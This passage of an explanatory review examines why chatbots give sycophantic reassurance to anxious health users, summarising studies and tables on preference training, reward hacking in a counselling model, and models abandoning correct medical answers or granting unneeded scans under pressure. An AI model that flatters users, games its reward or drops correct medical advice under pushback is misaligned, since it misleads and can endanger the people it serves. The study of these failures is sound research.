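After the live conversation, people who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversation and one of the imagined-dispute experiments, they also reported 6 to 9% more trust in the sycophantic model and rated their likelihood of returning to it with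 similar questions 13% higher.

Cheng and colleagues controlled which kind of reply people received, so their experiments are good evidence that people can prefer a reply that makes their judgement worse. The evidence that sycophancy leads to return visits is more limited, because participants said they would return but the researchers did not follow them to see if they did. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of being told they were wrong. The researchers explain that a neutral condition was hard to create because participants often read supposedly neutral replies as approval.

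Unlike someone who has quarrelled with a friend, a person with health anxiety usually doesn't want approval for something they have done. But if they too trust the most comforting source and go back to it, a developer who measures satisfaction or return visits would conclude that the product is working well. Cheng and colleagues worry that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy because users trust sycophantic chatbots and return to them.

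### Warmth, and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Developers may also encourage agreement unintentionally when they train models to be pleasant. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) showed that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

The Meta team found a related effect when a language model did the rating. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or suppressed these values. The versions trained to emphasise them agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, and values chosen at random pushed the results in both directions, but it shows that kind-sounding instructions can reward agreement even without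 a human rater.

In one of their imagined-dispute experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared friendly, human-like replies with neutral, machine-like ones. The tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt, but whether the replies endorsed the participants' behaviour made a large difference. Training for warmth seems risky because it changes what a model says as well as how it says it. A chatbot could in principle be kind to someone with headaches without expressing more certainty about the cause.

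The best-known example in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026). Shapira and colleagues cite reports, including OpenAI's own account, that attribute this kind of regression to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

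OpenAI's account is informative because the company can see its own training data, but it is hard for outsiders, who can't, to check. The account is consistent with what we would expect mathematically if a developer rewards immediate approval too heavily. Immediate approval is an especially poor guide to whether an answer helped when the user is in a reassurance loop.

### How much preference training explains

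If preference training were the main cause of sycophancy, models should become much more sycophantic at that stage than at any other. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this with three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. For every version, they measured how often the model gave up a correct maths or medical answer when a user argued with it, how much it agreed with users' opinions, and how readily it validated people who asked for advice.

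By the end of supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models were on average already about as sycophantic as the finished versions. Their scores on the advice test had risen by 27 to 35 points between the end of pre-training and the end of supervised fine-tuning. Across nine comparisons (three models on three tests), preference training increased sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and reduced it or left it unchanged in the other five.

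Yang and colleagues think the amount of data is part of the explanation. They scored the training examples using a pattern in the models' internal activity that goes with sycophantic answers. In the preference data, the preferred answers scored higher on average than the rejected ones for all three models, which fits what Sharma's team found about raters. But the examples in supervised fine-tuning were about as sycophantic on average, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many of them.

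These results show that sycophancy doesn't always begin with preference training. Human preferences may still have contributed, because larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the text for the supervised stage. Raters' tastes could have reached the small models through that text. Yang's team acknowledges this possibility, and also that larger models may behave differently.

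In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) suggest that researchers have disagreed about the origin of sycophancy because the word covers at least two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions, sometimes putting a wrong suggestion in the question and sometimes objecting after the model had answered.

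Even models with only pre-training moved towards an answer suggested in the question, and they gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. This doesn't require any wish to please, since a professor's claim in ordinary writing often does predict what comes next. But when the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pre-trained models that the team could test mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than its pre-trained original.

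This behaviour had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 models and increased it in OLMo 2 models. The later stages of training therefore matter, but preference training isn't the only one that can produce the problem.

The two teams' results don't fully agree. In Yang's test, the pre-trained models gave up correct answers in 59 to 78% of cases. However, Yang's simulated users offered arguments and citations for a wrong answer, while the objection in Yao's test gave no reason. Yao's team also measured only which letter a model chose, so their results may not apply to the long replies that people get from a chatbot.

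Sycophancy can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before a question, much as a chatbot with a memory might receive one. Without any retraining, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the study's scoring instructions.

### Agreement is not the same as comfort

Most of this research measures whether a model agrees with a user's beliefs or approves of their actions. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) and *Stop Listening to Me!* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) both found that models sometimes drop a correct medical answer when a user suggests a wrong one. But a worried person who wants comfort isn't quite like a user who insists on a false claim.

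Someone who asks "Are you sure it isn't a brain tumour?" believes or half believes it is one, and hopes to hear that it isn't. A model that favours the belief will make a tumour sound more likely, while one that favours the hope will rule it out too firmly. This may partly explain the mix of comfort and alarm in Lazzaro's test of ChatGPT, although long lists of possible causes could also reflect thoroughness.

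Preference training amplifies whichever leaning the reward model scores more highly. To find out which one raters favour, researchers could show them pairs of answers about a symptom that contain the same facts and differ only in how certain they sound. Ideally, some of the raters would have the symptom and be worried about it. Sharma's team analysed general requests for help, the Meta team analysed agreement with claims, and Cheng's team studied disputes between people, so their results can't be used to replace the illustration's 60% with a real figure.

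## Why does a chatbot answer again instead of noticing the repetition?

When the person with headaches asks for the sixth time, the first five questions and answers are normally still in the context window. The model has the information to write "you've asked me this a few times tonight", but it usually just answers again. Several explanations are possible, and some have much better evidence than others.

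### Ratings usually cover one reply

The best-supported reason is that preference training mostly scores single replies. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that widely used preference datasets consist mainly of single-turn pairs, or of longer conversations whose two versions differ only in the last reply. Comparing two whole conversations takes raters much longer, so it costs more.

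When a rater compares two replies to a single message, they see no earlier questions, so "a tumour is very unlikely" looks the same whether the user is reading it for the first time or the sixth. In a longer conversation, the rater could see the repetition and prefer a reply that mentions it, but only if the dataset contains such conversations. In both cases, the rater doesn't know what the user did next, so the ratings used to train the reward model don't reflect whether the user felt better for twenty minutes and then asked again.

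Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a very similar example in *Position*, which argues for chatbots optimised for long-term well-being. Someone keeps asking for reassurance about another person's ambiguous romantic signals, and the chatbot replies that the person is probably just busy. Each answer may be fine on its own, but over weeks the answers can delay an honest look at the situation, and rating each reply separately would not penalise this. The paper describes this gap in the ratings well, though it presents an argument rather than an experiment.

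It is less clear how much difference longer training conversations would make. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that adding multi-turn data to the training of a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, improved its replies at every turn and made them decline less over longer conversations. But preference training on single-turn data alone also helped, narrowing the gap between the model's win rates on single-turn and multi-turn tests from 13.9 to 5.4 points. Some of what a model learns from single replies therefore carries over to longer conversations. These tests measured general quality, so we can't tell from them whether either kind of training would help with repeated questions.

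### Adding up the ratings can make it worse

Developers could address this by scoring the whole conversation, but the result depends on how they do it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters give a reassuring reply 0.8, and the user asks again 70% of the time after reading it. A reply that sets a limit, perhaps by pointing out that the question has already been covered and suggesting a break until morning, gets 0.6, and the user asks again 30% of the time.

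If the model always gives the same kind of reply and the chance of another question is always p, the expected number of replies is 1 / (1 − p). The expected totals are:

reassurance: 0.8 / (1 − 0.7) = 2.67

setting a limit: 0.6 / (1 − 0.3) = 0.86

Reassurance scores only 0.2 higher on a single reply, but its total over the whole conversation is about three times as high, mostly because the conversation lasts longer. A model trained to maximise this total would learn to prolong the cycle of repeated questions and reassurance.

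A developer could subtract a penalty, c, each time the user returns with the question. If p is the chance that the user returns after each answer, the expected number of returns is p / (1 − p), which is 2.33 for reassurance and 0.43 for the limit. The totals become 2.67 − 2.33c for reassurance and 0.86 − 0.43c for the limit. They are equal when c is 0.95, and the limit has the higher total when c is larger.

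| How the conversation is scored | Reassurance | Setting a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating per reply | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Sum of ratings | 2.67 | 0.86 |
| Sum, minus 0.80 per return | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Sum, minus 0.95 per return | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Sum, minus 1.20 per return | −0.13 | 0.34 |

A penalty of 0.80 for each extra reassuring reply cancels that reply's rating, but reassurance still scores higher overall because its first reply was rated higher. Only a penalty above 0.95 reverses the order. Averaging the ratings removes the bonus for length but keeps the raters' original preference.

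The sum also depends on where zero is set. In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two scores matters, so a developer could lower every score by 1 without changing any prediction about which reply raters prefer. The ratings would become −0.2 and −0.4, the totals would become −0.67 and −0.57, and setting a limit would have the higher total. Developers who add up reward scores therefore need to decide what a score of zero means, because it affects whether the model learns to prolong conversations.

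Penalizing a model equally every time a user returns would also be dangerous in health conversations. Someone who comes back because they have just had a seizure is doing the right thing, and a model trained to avoid all returns might learn to discourage them from coming back. The penalty would have to apply only when the user repeats a question without new information, so developers would first need a reliable way to detect such repetition.

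### Experiments with whole-conversation rewards

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) describes a method in which raters compare entire conversations, so they can consider effects that appear only later. The method doesn't automatically reward extra turns, but raters still have to recognise that a conversation full of comforting answers went badly.

Much of the later work concerns tasks with a clear result. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) cites a model whose accuracy on school maths problems rose from 77.5% to 83.9% after multi-turn preference training. A program can check the final answer in a maths conversation, but a conversation about a headache that a doctor has already examined produces no such answer.

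Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, estimate a reply's value by simulating how the conversation might continue. They score each simulated conversation for success at the task, add an LLM judge's rating of its interactivity, and subtract a length penalty of at most 1. The penalty would count against a reassurance loop, but the interactivity rating might favour one, since a worried user who keeps asking can look very engaged. The method simulates only a few turns ahead, so it would also miss someone who comes back the next morning. Wu and colleagues tested it on documents, code and maths. On the document task, it did better than rewarding only the immediate reply.

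Averaging scores over several replies has failed in a setting closer to health anxiety. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to act as a counsellor, using a reward model built on the preferences of clinical psychologists. In one experiment, the model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and received the average of their scores. The scores kept rising, but the model's results on a separate test of mental health conversations first improved and then got worse. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. It also happened when they trained the model on single replies.

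A developer may also count returns as a good thing. Slingshot AI makes Ash, a mental health support chatbot. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Slingshot AI, describe training a model to predict what users would do after each reply, such as gain an insight, complain, or come back within a few days. They combined 26 of these predictions into one score, in which a return counts in the reply's favour, whereas in the worked example it counts against the reply.

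In simulated conversations, choosing replies only by how likely users were to agree with them produced 95% of the gain in predicted returns achieved with the combined score. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a form of sycophancy. Users also wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which the researchers interpret as people disclosing less rather than feeling better. A calmer transcript therefore doesn't prove that reassurance worked.

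The team trained a model on the combined score, then tested it with about 6,700 real users in each group. Next-day returns rose by 2.15 percentage points and returns after a week by 2.60, and users showed more signs of insight and positive mood. Zhu and colleagues argue that people must return to a support app to benefit from it, and that heavier use of Ash is associated with greater improvement in depression. That is reasonable for an app that people use to work on their problems, but a return looks the same in a usage log whether someone is making progress or their relief has worn off. The same reward could therefore harm people in reassurance loops, though Zhu and colleagues did not study repeated health questions.

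### Patience and embarrassment

A language model, unlike a relative, produces its sixth reply to a repeated question in much the same way as its first. Saini and Bailen write in a Straits Times essay that chatbots will answer the same question asked three different ways, and that their replies will match the user's emotional intensity.

People may also feel less embarrassed repeating a question to a chatbot. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Technological folie à deux* that socially anxious people may prefer chatbots because there is no risk of rejection. Someone who would be ashamed to ring a nurse for the sixth time can ask a chatbot again without facing anyone's impatience.

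Chatbots almost certainly don't run out of patience, so impatience doesn't stop them from answering again. They could still write an impatient reply, because they learn from human writing, which contains plenty of them. However, raters are unlikely to prefer such a reply, and it would probably upset a frightened person without helping them. A chatbot could also mention the repetition kindly, and its lack of impatience doesn't explain why it usually fails to do so.

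### What carries over to a new chat

A new chat doesn't include earlier chats unless the product adds information from them. Many chatbots, including ChatGPT, now have memory features that do this without retraining the model. They typically save short notes about the user or search earlier chats for relevant passages, then put this text into the context window.

Whether the model can recognise a repeated question depends on what the product keeps and retrieves. A note such as "has tension headaches, worries about brain tumours" could make the next answer more personal, but it wouldn't show that the user asked six times last night. To show that, the product would need to record when the user asked and whether anything had changed since.

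Missing memory is a good explanation when someone asks in a new chat each time and the product carries nothing over. It can't explain six questions in one short conversation, where all the earlier turns are available. More memory may not solve the problem. In the Meta experiments, giving models a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement. Users can also get around a limit. Dohnány and colleagues note that anyone dissatisfied with a chatbot's manner can give it new instructions or start a fresh conversation.

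### Training against needless refusals

Models trained to refuse dangerous requests can start refusing harmless ones too. To prevent this, developers can include harmless questions in training and treat a refusal as a mistake. "Could this headache be a brain tumour?" is a harmless question with a useful answer, so a model trained this way should learn to answer it. If the training examples contain only the question, without a history of the user asking it repeatedly, they don't teach the model to respond differently the sixth time.

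Anderson and colleagues describe the usual standard of helpfulness as complying with a request unless a safety rule requires refusal. They argue that this standard makes the chatbot a compliant concierge, even when a coach who sometimes challenges the user might serve them better. They also note that users complained when a chatbot was too affirming and again when it became cold, so developers have reason to be careful about making models less accommodating.

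Training against needless refusals is a plausible explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. Testing it would require comparing how two copies of a model handle repeated questions when only one has had this training. Such training could make a model less likely to withhold an answer, but that doesn't explain why it would fail to mention the repetition. A chatbot can do so without refusing, by repeating the answer in one sentence and then asking what has made the worry come back.

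### Earlier replies and the user's framing

A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the text in its context window. After five rounds of a worried question followed by a calm answer, another calm answer is a natural continuation, because the earlier rounds in effect serve as examples of how to reply. This follows from how language models work, but we can't infer from it how strong the effect is compared with training.

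Models also adapt to the user. In a 2025 draft of their paper, Dohnány and colleagues point out that even typing "thanks!" instead of "thanks" reveals a preference that can affect later replies. Repeatedly describing a headache as a possible tumour is a much stronger cue. Saini and Bailen report that chatbots often mirror the language of patients with delusions and treat their delusions as plausible premises to explore. A chatbot could similarly come to treat a tumour as the main topic of the conversation, even though the doctor found nothing abnormal.

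For the final version of the paper, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each. One copy of the model GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia who was worried about an incident at work, and another played the chatbot. Greater paranoia in either one led to greater paranoia in the other. The simulations show that a model's replies can drift towards the user's fears, but not how real people react. The researchers had also instructed the chatbot to take on one of six personas, some of which encouraged paranoia. They describe many aspects of their account as speculative.

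The model's earlier replies make it more likely to repeat "very unlikely", while the user's persistent doubt makes it more likely to treat the tumour as a serious possibility. To separate these influences, researchers could keep the user's five questions, replace the earlier answers with ones that gently set a limit, and see whether the sixth reply also sets one.

### Offers of further help

A closing offer, such as the checklist in Lazzaro's test, suggests to a worried person that there is more to find out. It also makes replying easy, since they only need to type "yes".

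Developers have good reasons to train a model to keep a conversation going. In a study by Wu and colleagues, 201 people wrote documents with the help of different models. A model trained to ask useful questions and make suggestions increased their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Someone who asks for help with an article often hasn't said what tone they want, so a question saves them work. But the person with headaches already has an answer, and asking whether they'd like to go through the warning signs again may only restart the worry.

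Endings like this can spread without anyone intending it. When Baldo and colleagues trained their counselling model on the reward model alone, it increasingly asked several questions at once and ended replies with a question that offered two options. Averaging the reward over several turns didn't prevent this. Retraining the reward model with about 15,000 extra pairs that favoured replies without the unwanted habits left it just as easy to exploit, mostly through different habits. These results show that a reward model can spread a conversational habit well beyond the situations where it is useful, though they don't show that the questions harmed anyone, since counsellors are supposed to ask questions.

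There is less evidence that closing offers prolong real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people who had become caught up in delusions with a chatbot. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation, and people who are already absorbed may write or prompt more such messages. Romantic interest is also very different from an offer of a checklist. To measure the effect of closing offers, a developer could remove them for a random half of users and compare how many people in each group ask the same health question again.

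### The case for ordinary instruction-following

A chatbot may repeat an answer because it has learned to answer questions but hasn't learned that a repeated question can mean something different from a new one. If someone asked six times how long to boil an egg, it would probably tell them six times, and we wouldn't call that sycophancy. Its repeated answers to health questions may have the same cause, rather than a sycophantic preference for the user's comfort over their interests.

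Instruction-following is the simplest explanation for the sixth correct answer, and it fits what we know about training data. If the cause is instead sycophancy, developers need to stop rewarding replies for pleasing the user. If it is instruction-following, a model with no tendency to flatter would still answer six times, and developers would have to teach it when to do something other than answer.

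Instruction-following doesn't explain everything, though. Nobody asked ChatGPT to praise Lazzaro for her question or offer her a checklist. It also listed possible causes of her pain despite her instruction to restrict such conversations. A model that only followed instructions would have had to choose between her earlier request and her latest question, and ChatGPT mostly went with the latest. This could be because models give more weight to recent messages or because answering pleases users more than holding back, but one informal test isn't enough to determine which.

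The two explanations also overlap. Anderson and colleagues argue that preference training helped make compliance the default because raters like smooth interactions. If so, learning to follow instructions and learning to please people may be partly the same process.

An experiment could still separate them by changing what the user wants to hear while keeping the medical facts the same. Researchers would ask the same question six times in each conversation, run enough conversations to account for chance variation between replies, and make the following changes.

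| Change to the conversation | Expected from instruction-following alone | Expected if sycophancy contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The user hopes to hear that the headache is harmless, or hopes for support in asking for a scan | The same likelihood and advice for both users | Each reply leans towards what the user hopes to hear |
| The user asks a worrying question, or a neutral one with an equally uncertain answer | Both answers stay equally cautious when repeated | The worrying question gets more certain or more flattering answers over time |
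| The user says at the start that they don't want a repeated answer, then asks again calmly or while pleading | The model keeps to the request about equally often | The model gives in more often when the user pleads |

The comparison in the first row is the most informative, because instruction-following alone wouldn't explain why a model changed its estimate to suit the user's hopes. The comparison in the last row is harder to interpret, because pleading can count as a new instruction and a distressed person may need a different kind of help. Judges would have to check whether the model repeated the medical reassurance or offered support without it.

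Researchers could also fine-tune a copy of the model on a modest number of conversations in which the reply briefly acknowledges the repetition, without training it to handle flattery or disagreement differently. If the copy then acknowledged the repetition when users repeated new health questions, but was as sycophantic as before on other tests, that would be strong evidence that the original model had mainly lacked examples of such replies.

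## Does the medical answer stay the same when the user asks again?

Asking a question again adds no medical evidence, so the answer should stay the same. Suppose that after the doctor's examination finds nothing abnormal, the person with headaches has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a brain tumour (an invented figure). If they ask ten times and have no new symptoms, the chance is still 1 in 1,000, so a chatbot has no reason to make a tumour sound more or less likely.

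A new sign is different. Its likelihood ratio is how many times more common the sign is in people who have the disease than in people who don't. To update a risk, we write it as odds, multiply by the likelihood ratio and convert back to a probability. A risk of 1 in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999, so for a sign with a likelihood ratio of 20:

new odds = 20 × (1 / 999) = 20 / 999

new probability = 20 / (20 + 999) ≈ 2%

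A tumour would still be unlikely, but the risk would be about 20 times higher and the advice should change.

The parents of a 31-year-old engineer in Seattle sued OpenAI in California on 27 October 2026 over advice they allege ChatGPT gave her about reducing her medication. She had had epilepsy for about 17 years. *“华人女工程师癫痫离世”背后* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 新周刊, reports that the complaint alleges she repeatedly told ChatGPT about worries and physical changes as she cut the dose, and that it responded with more reassurance and more advice on cutting it. She died in February, and the medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy.

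### How chance variation can feed doubt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers to the tumour question contain an alarming remark, such as a mention of tumours that doctors missed at first. The chance that ten independent answers all avoid such a remark is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one alarming remark is about 40%. For someone who asks six times, as in the headache example, it is about 26%.

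The person's risk of a tumour would still be 1 in 1,000 after the remark. The chatbot gets the same description every time, so it is equally likely to make the remark whether or not the person has a tumour, which gives the remark a likelihood ratio of 1. But a frightened person may well take the remark as something the chatbot overlooked earlier, and ask again.

Chance variation can also produce false reassurance. If a symptom needs a doctor's attention and 5% of answers fail to say so, someone who hopes to avoid the appointment and asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one of those answers.

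These calculations assume that the answers are independent, which is most realistic when the person opens a new chat each time. Within a single conversation, earlier answers, including any alarming remark, can influence later ones.

We would need to know how much real medical answers vary when the question stays the same. Data from Ping and colleagues could help. As part of a larger experiment, they asked five models 500 medical questions without any false claim or pressure, and the models answered correctly 90.0% of the time. Accuracy was 83.4% when the researchers didn't include the verified answer in the model's instructions.

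That average could describe two very different chatbots. One might answer 83% of the questions correctly every time and the rest wrongly every time, so asking again would change nothing. Another might have an 83% chance of being right each time on every question, so someone who asked it the same question ten times would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Judging by the number of trials, the team asked each model each question 120 times under each set of instructions, so their data should show which description is closer.

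Rewording a question can also change the answer. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes a study in which people discussed medical scenarios with chatbots. Slight changes in how they worded a question or which symptom they emphasised often led to dramatically different advice. Some of the differences in advice may have been reasonable responses to the new emphasis, but a person who rephrases the same worry six times could easily get conflicting answers without ever disputing one.

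### When a user challenges a correct answer

In most experiments on changed medical answers, the user says something false. Ping and colleagues' main experiment, from August 2026, is a very large example. It used 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection of consumer health questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites. For each question, a language model wrote a plausible false claim, and a licensed physician checked that it was false.

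The researchers varied who the user claimed to be (four roles), what evidence the user cited (three levels), when the false claim appeared, and whether the model's instructions contained the verified answer. This gave 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 conditions. They ran each condition ten times per question on each of five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

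In single-turn trials, the false claim came in the same message as the question. In multi-turn trials, the model first answered the question without the false claim, and the user then disagreed. The researchers counted only multi-turn trials in which the first answer was correct, so the multi-turn rate measures how often a model gave up a correct answer. About 90% of trials met this condition.

The models endorsed the false claim in 2.53% of single-turn trials and 6.99% of multi-turn trials. The single-turn trials had no filter to exclude models that couldn't answer the question correctly, so such models may account for some of the 2.53%. Their errors would raise the single-turn rate, so they can't explain why the multi-turn rate was higher.

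| Condition | Claim in the first message | Claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 2.53% | 6.99% |
| User is a layperson | 2.01% | 5.05% |
| User claims to be a nurse | 2.24% | 5.77% |
| User claims to be a medical student | 2.98% | 8.15% |
| User claims to be a physician | 2.91% | 9.01% |
| No evidence | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented study | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Invented guidelines and expert agreement | 3.08% | 5.67% |
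| Verified answer in the instructions | 1.34% | 6.30% |
| No verified answer | 3.73% | 7.80% |

In multi-turn trials, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave in 0.41% of the time, compared with 14.12% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B. GPT-OSS was the only one of the five models that gave in less often after answering than before answering.

Invented evidence made models more likely to accept a claim in the first message but less likely to accept one after they had answered. The two models whose written reasoning the team could analyse spent more of it examining the fake source when it came as a follow-up. A model may have more opportunity to notice that a citation looks wrong when it has nothing else to do in that turn. Qwen2.5-72B was an exception, giving in more often to a single fake study (12.55%) than to a bare assertion (7.91%).

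The layperson and bare-assertion conditions are probably closest to the situation of most anxious users, who have no fake guidelines to cite. In those trials the user told the model "I don't think that's right", repeated something they had read online, and asked whether it was sure. That question invites the model to examine its earlier answer, and the reasoning traces suggest that doing so can lead it to give in. Models gave in less than 2% of the time when they spent very little of their reasoning on their previous answer, but about 77% of the time when they spent over 40% of it that way. There were few traces at the high end, and the researchers point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. A model that is already about to give in may also write more about its earlier mistake.

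Even when their instructions included the verified answer, models abandoned it in 6.30% of multi-turn trials. A product that looks up reliable medical information before replying could therefore still drop a correct answer when a user objects.

The type of question mattered more than the choice of model. Across all conditions, models gave in 16.59% of the time on questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk of it, compared with 1.8 to 5.5% on other types. "How likely is it that this is a tumour?" resembles the first type, although MedQuAD's questions are about populations and the person with headaches is asking about themselves.

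The experiment tested no closed commercial models, such as those in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and each conversation contained only one challenge. GPT-OSS scored the replies and was also one of the models tested, though its scores agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of 480.

### Why an earlier test found the opposite

Ping and colleagues note that SycEval, a 2025 evaluation by Fanous and colleagues, also used MedQuAD but found more sycophancy when the false claim came first. SycEval tested three closed models, so the choice of models may explain some of the difference.

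The two studies also counted different things. According to Yang and colleagues, who later reused SycEval's procedure, another model writes rebuttals to any valid answer, right or wrong. Changing a wrong answer may be an improvement. Ping's team counted only moves towards a claim that a physician had confirmed was false. This difference makes the overall rates hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why the order of the results reversed.

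The wording of the challenges may explain more. Yang's team presents each rebuttal once after the model's answer and once at the start of a new conversation, just before the question, so the model faces a full counterargument both times. In Ping's experiment, the user who made a claim in the first message politely asked whether their understanding was correct, while the user in the multi-turn version openly disagreed. Because a request to check a belief makes it easy to say no, part of the gap between 2.53% and 6.99% could come from the user's tone rather than from the model having already answered.

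The two results don't show whether a model is easier to mislead before or after it has answered. Ping's multi-turn trials more closely match the case of a user who got a correct answer and comes back doubting it.

### Several challenges in a row

A reassurance loop usually has more than two turns. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with four follow-up messages of increasing force. The user first expressed mild confusion or asked for clarification, then reasserted a mistaken idea, gave a personal counterexample, and finally questioned whether an AI could be trusted. The test used 897 written case reports that asked for a diagnosis and 1,000 research questions with the answer yes, no or maybe.

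The table gives the percentage of cases in which some of these models still held their original answer.

| Model | Diagnosis, after one message | Diagnosis, after four | Research question, after one message | Research question, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.1% | 91.9% | 88.6% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 81.3% | 89.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 62.0% | 17.4% |
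| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38.6% | 44.8% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 53.4% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 4.7% | 53.9% | 14.3% |

The results after one follow-up message are the most relevant to a worried user, because a person who says they are a bit confused puts very little pressure on the model. Both Claude models still changed more than half of their diagnoses at that point. However, another model, o4-mini, wrote all the follow-ups to try to change the answer, so even a mild message may have hinted at a different diagnosis. o4-mini also judged whether the answer had changed. Kim's team counted any change as sycophancy, whether the original answer was right or wrong.

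On the research questions, most models were more likely to abandon correct answers than incorrect ones. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its correct answers and 68.4% of its incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign of badly misplaced confidence. They also observed that OpenAI's models tended to answer "maybe" and keep that answer. If many of the incorrect answers were "maybe", the difference may be partly because a hedged answer is easier to defend than a definite one.

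The researchers also noticed that all the models used phrases such as "you raise a valid point", including those that rarely changed their answers. Gemini models tended to follow the phrase with "but" and Claude models with "and". The observation is informal, but it suggests that a model can acknowledge a user's doubt without changing its answer.

George Mallon's fears moved from one illness to another. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this pattern in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*. They gave 17 models multiple-choice medical questions, starting with two options and adding another in each turn. Each time, they asked the model to keep its answer or switch, without arguing for the new option.

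On MedQA, a set of questions based on the US medical licensing exam, the models chose the right answer 57.4% of the time on average when they saw all the options at once. When the options arrived one by one, they chose the right answer and kept it to the end only 41.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, dropped only from 90.5% to 89.8%.

Three Qwen 3 models, the 8B, 14B and 32B versions, account for much of the average fall. With four options, a model has to choose between its answer and an alternative three times, so choosing at random would preserve the right answer in 12.5% of cases. On a set of difficult cases from JAMA journals, these models preserved it in 12.8 or 12.9%. Results so similar and so close to chance suggest that the models couldn't handle the format of the test, rather than that they were sycophantic. Without these three models, the average fall on MedQA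 shrinks from 16.4 percentage points to less than 8.

Guo's team also replaced the right answer with "none of the above", which resembles a healthy person suggesting one disease after another. GPT-5.2 rejected every wrong suggestion in 69.5% of MedQA questions but only 49.0% of the JAMA cases. The paper compares these rates with a baseline identical to the models' ordinary accuracy, so the final rates are more informative than the reported drop. They suggest that even a strong model may be worse at repeatedly saying that nothing on the list fits than at defending a specific diagnosis. Real conversations differ from this test because an exam question normally has a right answer, while a worried person's list may not contain one.

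Patients can also press for a test or treatment without claiming anything false. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pushed 20 models for unnecessary care in 1,875 encounters. Individual models gave in between 0 and 100% of the time. Overall, the models gave in to 38.8% of requests for imaging and 25.0% of requests for opioids. The imaging result is the most relevant to headaches, because someone who can't accept "very unlikely" will often want a scan. *MedPRESS* (2026) also found frequent unsafe agreement in 600 five-turn dialogues with patients who applied pressure. Changing the model's instructions only partly reduced it.

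### Asking for a second look without a false claim

The person with headaches asks "are you sure?" without proposing another diagnosis. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested some similar follow-ups in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*. They gave five models 1,273 MedQA questions and followed each answer with a second message. Some messages only asked the model to check its work. Others said that someone else favoured a particular wrong answer, or supplied background information that pointed towards one.

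The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the "double-check" column, a message asked the model to double-check given the stakes. MedGemma is Google's family of medical models.

| Model | First answer | After "double-check" | After a wrong suggestion (average of five) | After misleading "relevant information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 48.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 89.5% | 47.8% |
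| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5% | 90.8% | 87.0% | 32.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7% | 84.6% | 69.1% | 27.6% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2% | 64.2% | 54.2% | 24.4% |

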